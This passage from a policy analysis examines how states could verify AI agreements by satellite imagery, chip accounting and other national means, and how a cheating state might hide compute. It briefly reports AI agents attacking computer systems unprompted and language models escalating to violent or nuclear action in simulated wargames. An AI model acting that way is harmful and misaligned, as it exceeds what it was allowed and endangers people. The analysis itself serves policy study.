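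The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures much better. Khazna was exaggerating its progress, while a state evading a treaty would understate it, but pictures would reveal an extra building as well as a missing one.

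The second site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had installed about 200,000 AI chips. The local utility had published the capacities of two of its substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. The analyst noticed a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one and inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's later plans confirmed this, but the inference depended on the published figure for the neighboring substation.

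Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its total power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity is 300 megawatts. This supports the method, though such a wide range could easily include the published figure by chance. The check was also not fully independent, because the analyst had helped Epoch AI label its satellite pictures.

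Colossus also had gas turbines to generate its own electricity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, permits covered 15 of them, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite picture from October showed 12, within a new allowance of 15. The organisation thinks the original 35 could have been counted in satellite pictures as well. Turbines, like silos, are large outdoor objects, so a rule about their number is easy to check. But many data centers have none, because they take their power from the grid.

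### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of data centers explains how its analysts use this. They identify the type of cooling unit in a picture, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they estimate how much heat one such unit can remove. Then they calculate:

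IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment draws. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the operator, gives the peak power of the whole site. A second formula gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

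Epoch AI sets this overhead at a factor of 1.74 for many chips, so a building with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,000 of them. The last step converts that number into H100-equivalents using the chips' rated speed.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions. Epoch AI estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

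Few estimates are likely to come that close. The product specifications alone would allow an error of a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could check its estimates against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, its analysts adjusted the model partly to fit the reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

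The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. According to Epoch AI, the site that draws the most IT power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, draws 946 megawatts but has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more per megawatt. Where Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the site's opening date, but an analyst studying a secret site might have neither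 piece of information.

These errors are much larger than the 2 percent error in the American forecast of Soviet submarine launchers in 1975. If a state declared that a site drew 300 megawatts when it really drew 420, the discrepancy would be within a factor of 1.4. The extra 120 megawatts could run roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. Understating the power of a declared site might therefore be easier than hiding a new one.

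Photographs also show a data center's capacity better than its use. A fan looks much the same at any speed, and data centers typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of the power they could. Thermal cameras may reveal more about use. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day or night. A SatVu executive told DataCentreNews UK that such images show a site's activity as it happens. If this vendor's claim is correct, a government could check whether a data center that was supposed to be shut down was still running, but not what it was computing.

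Satellites are best at monitoring data centers during construction. A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and images of the unfinished building may show where rows of servers will stand. If a state had to build a new site for a forbidden training run, outsiders would have much longer to notice the construction than the run itself.

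### How small a site outsiders can find

Finding an unreported data center is harder than measuring a known one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how sites of different sizes would differ from ordinary buildings, mainly in their cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
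| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is suspicious. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance from outside.

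Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets sharply worse below that size. They cite a test of Joshua Clymer's (2025) program for identifying data centers. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

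Four sites are too few to show how often such a program would fail. A program that found half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the program found, and they acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 relies on this single analysis. The cooling equipment is better evidence for a boundary near 10 megawatts, because cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

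The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic and considers satellite pictures poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even those of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, because the buildings may look too ordinary. The two views are less opposed than they seem, because recognising a data center in a picture of one is easier than searching a whole country, where a program would also have to reject a vast number of other buildings.

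Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts looked through pictures of Madison County until they found freshly cleared land. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A secret site would not be reported in the news, and it might not match a known design.

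A government could afford satellite images of an entire large country. At the lowest commercial rate, about $15 per square kilometre, one set covering all of China would cost roughly $140 million, and the major powers have their own satellites. Deciding which buildings in the images deserve a closer look is harder than getting the images.

Deliberate concealment makes this harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide. They did not test any method of concealment, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can. The size of a hidden site matters for an agreement because 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while 10,000 would need nearly ten months.

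### Accounting for the chips

Counting chips is another way to limit what a state could hide. Using Epoch AI's accounts, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, probably measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them, and had located the sites of 15 percent. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known companies.

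Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

Outside accounts of AI chips come mainly from financial data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses manufacturers' reported revenue and typical chip prices to estimate how many chips they have sold. To assign the chips to owners, according to its *Methodology*, the researchers start from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers supply about half of its data center revenue. They divide that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then check the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. For example, they first credited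 Meta with about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales, but raised the figure to about 13 percent because the lower one would have meant that Nvidia's share of Meta's spending fell in 2025, during an AI building boom.

These methods produce imprecise estimates, and the 90 percent ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 the organisation found it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

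AI computing capacity is easier to track because a few companies own most of it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats China as a single owner, so ownership estimates are least detailed for a country that any major agreement would have to cover.

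Customs records could fill only part of that gap. Chips that Huawei sells within China do not pass through customs as imports, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Smuggled chips do not appear in the records either. The researchers Grunewald and Fist estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Together, those chips might have formed a cluster near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to making up China's shortfall of millions of chips. It added an estimate of smuggled chips to its accounts in late April 2026.

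Outsiders who know who owns a chip may also still not know where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record locations, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Many AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, other products and customers.

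The share of chips at known locations has risen quickly. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent.

However, the number of chips at unlocated sites may not have fallen, because the total also grew, tripling in 2025 alone according to Epoch AI. When 15 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been located, about 17 million were elsewhere. The Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the four largest sites by power average about 1,080. If those figures are typical, the 96 sites hold 13 to 16 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46 percent of the total, another 15 to 19 million are elsewhere.

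Most of those are probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch AI mainly catalogues large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it expects to miss many below 100 megawatts, so the 46 percent does not measure what an intelligence agency could find. An agency could search for smaller sites and use secret sources, but in a closed country it would have far fewer of the permits and company statements that Epoch AI relies on.

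### Data centers under the sea

A state might also put its chips on the seabed, where no camera could photograph them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could work there. Companies have already tried the idea on a small scale. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder 36 metres down off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. A Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial capsules off the island of Hainan. Microsoft's cylinder drew 240 kilowatts, while the hypothetical cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which Teague and colleagues divide among 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

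Engineers could supply that much power by undersea cable, and the sea would cool the chips well. Repairs would be the main difficulty. Large training runs need technicians on hand to clean, reseat and replace the optical connections between chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

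Once in place, the cluster would be hard to detect by its heat. If a current of speed *v* carries the heat away, the water warms by roughly

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *h*)

where *P* is the power, *c* is the heat that warms a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), *w* is the width of the cluster and *h* is the depth of water that mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3 °C. Natural variation in sea temperature is at least that large, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be much easier to notice.

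The cluster's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect this, usually inside the other state's territorial waters. Even then, wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

Outsiders would have their best chance of detecting a seabed cluster while it was being built or repaired. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. These ships broadcast their positions, and outsiders can use radar satellites to look for any that stop broadcasting. But a cable laid before the agreement began, or one that looked like part of an ordinary commercial project, might not arouse suspicion. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building,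 where technicians could walk in. They did not measure how easily outsiders could detect those sites on land.

### Which methods need the other state's help

Electricity records could help find sites that look ordinary from above. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a customer with a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar demand. So do cryptocurrency mines, which run computers around the clock. The United States has 137 known mines, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A search for sites that draw 1 megawatt would also turn up hospitals and cold-storage warehouses.

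Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite pictures, since a data center disguised as a warehouse might still use far more electricity than a warehouse would. But a foreign government would normally need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and a state could keep a data center out of them by generating its power on site.

The main methods differ in how much help they need:

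| Method | Can a state use it without the other state's help? |
|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, radar and thermal images | Yes |
| Tracking ships by satellite | Yes |
| Company accounts and public permits | Yes, where companies and local authorities publish them |
| Customs records | Exporting countries can supply their own; the importer's need its help |
| Spies and informants | Yes, but results are unpredictable |
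| Aircraft and drones | No, unless they enter the airspace covertly |
| Utility power records | No, unless a spy or hacker obtains them |
| Vibration and sound sensors near a site | Usually not, because someone has to place them close by |
| Sonar surveys of coastal waters | No, unless covert; an agreement would have to allow them |

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building. Vibration sensors are more useful for underground sites, where they might detect pumps and cooling machinery. They have to be near the site, so inspectors can use them to check a suspected location but not to search a whole country. Intercepted communications would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network.

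Public records help Chinese analysts more than American ones. Epoch AI used six sources, including direct reports of capacity, to estimate the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the results ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. A Chinese analyst could read much of the same evidence, but an American analyst studying a site in China would often have to rely on satellite images alone.

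## Agreements proposed in 2025 and 2026, sorted by what national means could check

Outsiders can find most large data centers that nobody has tried to hide, and can roughly estimate their size. Whether national means could check a proposed AI agreement therefore depends largely on whether breaking it would require building something large.

Harack and colleagues divide possible agreements into five families. They also estimate how well states could verify an example of each by any method, including inspections:

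| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
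| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computer activity and responding to it | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The expected improvement for data centers would come from verification hardware installed inside them and from a shared data center that both sides had checked, not from better satellites. The "regulate" family is also too broad to show what national means could do, because it includes both limits on buildings and rules about software. Sorting the proposals by what an observer would have to find out is more useful.

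### Who would be bound

Researchers and campaigners have written the most detailed international proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight from 2024 and 2025. Four set numerical limits on computation: those by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The first two would also cap AI chip production.

Governments have proposed less. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a compact under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers managed the risks. AI would also have to serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. Burnham hopes the compact will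 be signed in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The United States and China have reached two narrower understandings, one on reporting AI incidents to each other and one on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

The AI companies' own proposals are mainly domestic or private. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human researchers, and would pace the development of the most advanced models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg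 Brockman proposed standards for AI developers to share, including limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A government can enforce its own laws by sending auditors into the companies, so it doesn't need satellites. But if the United States and China each passed such a law as part of a bargain, each would want to know whether the other was enforcing its own. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze that problem.

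| Rule | Who proposed it | What an observer would have to find out | Could national means check it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of data centers | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (international) | How much computing equipment a site holds | Largely, for big sites that nobody hides, because buildings and cooling equipment are visible |
| Limit on chip production | Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues (international) | How many AI chips each factory makes | A complete halt, probably; a numerical cap, no, because the output leaves in boxes |
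| Cap on training runs | All four groups (international) | How much computation went into one model | Only if a run above the cap needs a site that is itself illegal and easy to find |
| Testing and risk management | Burnham (international), Amodei (domestic), White House accord (domestic, voluntary) | What a developer tested, found and did about it | No, because the work happens on computers and in meetings |
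| Limit on a model's ability | Altman and Brockman (among companies) | How well the model performs | No, unless the developer releases the model |
| Pacing of AI research done by AI | Amodei (domestic) | How much of the research AI does, and how fast | No, because the same chips can do other work |
| Human control of weapons | Trump and Xi (international) | Whether a person made the decision | No, because an attack looks the same either way |
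| Notification of incidents | United States and China, Burnham (both international) | Whether something went wrong and the other side kept quiet | Only when the incident has effects outside the laboratory or the country |

### Limits on data centers and chip factories

Miotti and colleagues would prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would prohibit speeds above 10^20. If these limits apply to the rated speed of a single site, the first allows about 10,000 H100-equivalents (roughly 10 megawatts) and the second about 100,000 (roughly 100 megawatts). The first limit is right at the size where outsiders start to fail to detect ordinary, unconcealed data centers, and the second is well above it.

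Both proposals also require a licence at one hundredth of those speeds, or about 100 H100-equivalents for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre. Outsiders could not reliably find clusters that small. National means could therefore help enforce the outright prohibition but would contribute little to the licensing.

Neither limit would be easy to introduce. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, holds about eight times as many H100-equivalents as Aguirre's limit would allow. To comply, its owner would have to remove most of the chips, and foreign analysts could see that cooling equipment had been removed but not where the chips went. Estimates of a site's power can also be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so an observer could not prove that a site drawing 120 megawatts had exceeded a 100-megawatt limit.

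Chip factories are fewer than data centers and harder to hide. AI chips depend on ASML, TSMC and high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could halt production if they had to, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips. Even if simpler factories became good enough, they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers that used their chips.

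A cap is harder to monitor than a halt. An analyst can see whether a chip factory is operating, but not whether it made 100,000 or 200,000 AI chips this month, or made phone processors instead. The superpowers solved a similar problem at Votkinsk by stationing inspectors at the factory gate.

Controls on chip production would also make it easier to search for hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, hidden data centers could contain only chips made before the agreement. Those chips would be a serious problem at first, but they would gradually wear out and fall behind newer models.

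In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which VOA (2026) describes as a shared framework for protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, which could improve outside estimates of who has chips, but the declaration doesn't limit production. South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are based, signed it, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not.

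### Caps on training runs

The number of chips a developer needs for a training run is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *u* × *t*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *r* is the rated speed of one chip, *u* is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 running at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table applies this to the caps in the four proposals, and includes 10^26 for comparison:

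| Size of run (FLOP) | Proposed as a cap by | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Power | H100-equivalents for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | about 320 | 0.3 MW | about 80 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 3,200 | 3 MW | about 800 |
| 10^26 | None of the four | about 32,000 | 32 MW | about 8,000 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | about 320,000 | 320 MW | about 80,000 |

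The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. A developer would need one of the world's larger data centers to slightly exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP at one site in 90 days, but could slightly exceed a cap of 10^24 in the same time at a site that draws less power than some supermarkets. If outsiders can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, the smallest 90-day run that would require a site they can find is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two middle rows.

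The number of places to check also grows as the cap falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate for the larger sites is probably too low, especially for China. Both figures leave out unidentified data centers. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

Scher and colleagues do not expect satellites to enforce their low cap. They would move AI chips into monitored facilities and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored group that small could not break it quickly. They would also cap post-training, the further training of a finished model, at 10^23 FLOP. About 32 H100s could do that much in 90 days, and that is far too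 few chips for an outsider to notice.

Even when a violation requires a giant site, finding the site does not prove the violation, because outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing. National means can enforce a cap on training only if the agreement also forbids data centers large enough to exceed it.

Miotti and colleagues combine the two kinds of limit. A site at their speed limit, running at 40 percent utilization, would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so an observer who could confirm its size would hardly need to know what it was computing. At Aguirre's higher speed limit, the same run would take about 290 days, so an observer would still have to find out how the owner used the chips.

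Three changes would make violations harder to detect than they would be with a 90-day training run. The simplest is to train for longer. A developer who spent a year on 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000, and outsiders can't reliably find a site that small. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP would still need about 80,000. But rivals would improve during the longer run, and the developer would have to keep it secret for four times as long.

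A developer could also divide the run among several sites. Nine sites with slightly under 9,000 H100-equivalents each could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year if the distance between them did not reduce their efficiency. If it halved their efficiency, the run would take eighteen sites. Each site would be below the size that outsiders can reliably find, but more sites also mean more builders, technicians and suppliers who might talk. If the verifying state had a one in five chance of finding any particular site, and the chances were independent, it would find at least one of nine sites 87 percent of the time and at least one of eighteen 98 percent of the time. The chances would not be independent if the developer hid every site using the same successful method. Finding one site also would not reveal how large the whole run was.

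Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model without exceeding a fixed cap, though they don't change how many chips it takes to exceed it. Negotiators who wanted to keep prohibiting the same level of ability would have to lower the cap. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years. Training it in 90 days would then require about 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 320,000, and about 4,000 a year later.

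The effects of these changes multiply. With a one-year run and only two years of such progress, the developer would need about 9,000 H100-equivalents at a single site. The rate is only an illustration, but even slower progress would make a high cap harder to enforce from outside over time. More efficient chips would add to the difficulty because they need less power and cooling for the same amount of computation.

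### Testing, capability and pace

The evidence of whether developers follow rules on testing their models is in documents, computer records and employees' memories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. He calls this the key step for verifying promises about pacing and compares it to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

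AI companies also face a trade-off between transparency and security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not manipulate. If a domestic evaluator invited by the company has these difficulties, a foreign intelligence service working from outside would have much greater ones.

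Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each threshold of ability. For measuring ability they favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of words or word fragments in the test, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 10 percent would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave each 20 percent would have a perplexity of 5.

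Perplexity is a more exact quantity than "dangerous ability", but to measure it an inspector has to run the model on text that was not in its training data. Outsiders could do this with a model whose developer had published it, but not with one that a company or an army kept to itself, which is the kind a treaty would most need to cover. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but other developers would have to take them on trust.

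The company also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Satellites could not detect such a pause if the company used the chips for other work. Altman and Brockman complain that they make these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so the lack of verification already affects competing companies in the same country.

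Pacing rules would have to cover AI systems that do AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, if pacing becomes necessary, the US government should define thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. An inspector would need to know which experiments the systems were running, how much people contributed, and what share of the chips the work used. A data center running automated researchers looks the same from outside as one running customer-service programs.

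Fist and colleagues also want the United States to develop verification technology faster so that states that distrust each other can make agreements. The third step in Amodei's September essay is to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent possible, and he acknowledges that verifying their compliance is a challenge. Neither proposal depends on national means being enough.

### Human control of weapons

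Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first would cover a single drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign.

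VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the quoted passage does not mention weapons. The headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither has described any monitoring.

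A written text would not solve the verification problem. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher or the damage after a strike, but it cannot show whether an officer chose the target. Radio signals offer only weak clues, because a drone without a radio link may be attacking a target that a person approved before take-off, and a drone with a link may have an operator who only watches. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could replace it after they left, and few armed forces would let an adversary study how their weapons choose targets. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as the hardest of their examples to verify, even after years of preparation, because the devices are mobile and their uses are secret.

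A requirement that humans be "involved" is also weak. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues discuss an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Citing a *Military Times* investigation, they attribute the strike to an AI targeting system using old data that still listed the school as a military site, and to people who deferred to the system because events were moving so fast. If that account is right, human involvement did not prevent the strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, similarly told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must remain human, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

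Both governments have reasons to keep AI from starting a war by accident. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played the leaders of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These were simulations with models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about real command systems. But a government that took the danger seriously would want a human in charge of its nuclear weapons whether or not its rival could check, so in that narrow case the understanding may hold without verification. It is much less likely to hold for drones in combat, where waiting for a person's approval could lose a battle.

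Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They fear that rules on autonomous weapons will lack it too, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, because these weapons can also use civilian technology and the major powers again resist binding rules. As an alternative, they point to the treaty on cluster munitions, which a group of willing states negotiated outside the usual UN forum and 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make their use less acceptable, but the countries with the most advanced ones could decline to join.

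Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI. They discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

### Notification of incidents

The incident channel between the United States and China is a measure of this kind. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set it up, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It is meant to keep an AI incident, or a misunderstanding about one, from becoming a national security crisis. VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and the governments still communicated mainly through direct contact between senior officials.

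Each side can easily check that the channel works by using it, but it is much harder to know whether the other side reports everything it should. National means could detect some unreported incidents, mainly those that affect other countries. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. If such an attack reached foreign networks, their owners might notice it and trace its source, though they might not learn whether a person had ordered it. Outsiders would have nothing to observe if an accident stayed inside one laboratory.

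The Soviet government hid the accident that caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. A government that lost control of a secret AI project might have a similar reason to lie, since an honest report would reveal the project.

Even so, the channel can be useful without complete reporting. If an AI system in one country attacked the other's power grid, the first government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. The other government could compare this explanation with what it saw on its own networks before deciding how to respond.

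## How national means would support declarations and inspections

In most agreements proposed for AI, national means would be used more narrowly than they were under SALT. States would declare their chips and data centers, inspectors or monitoring devices would check how the owners used them, and intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from the declarations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan of this kind. It is a draft treaty, with commentary, that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and accept more intrusion than most governments would. A milder agreement could follow the same steps with looser limits.

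### From a declaration to an inspection

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to bring every group of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. It would also send a new international body a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a state could not report chips as scrap and keep using them.

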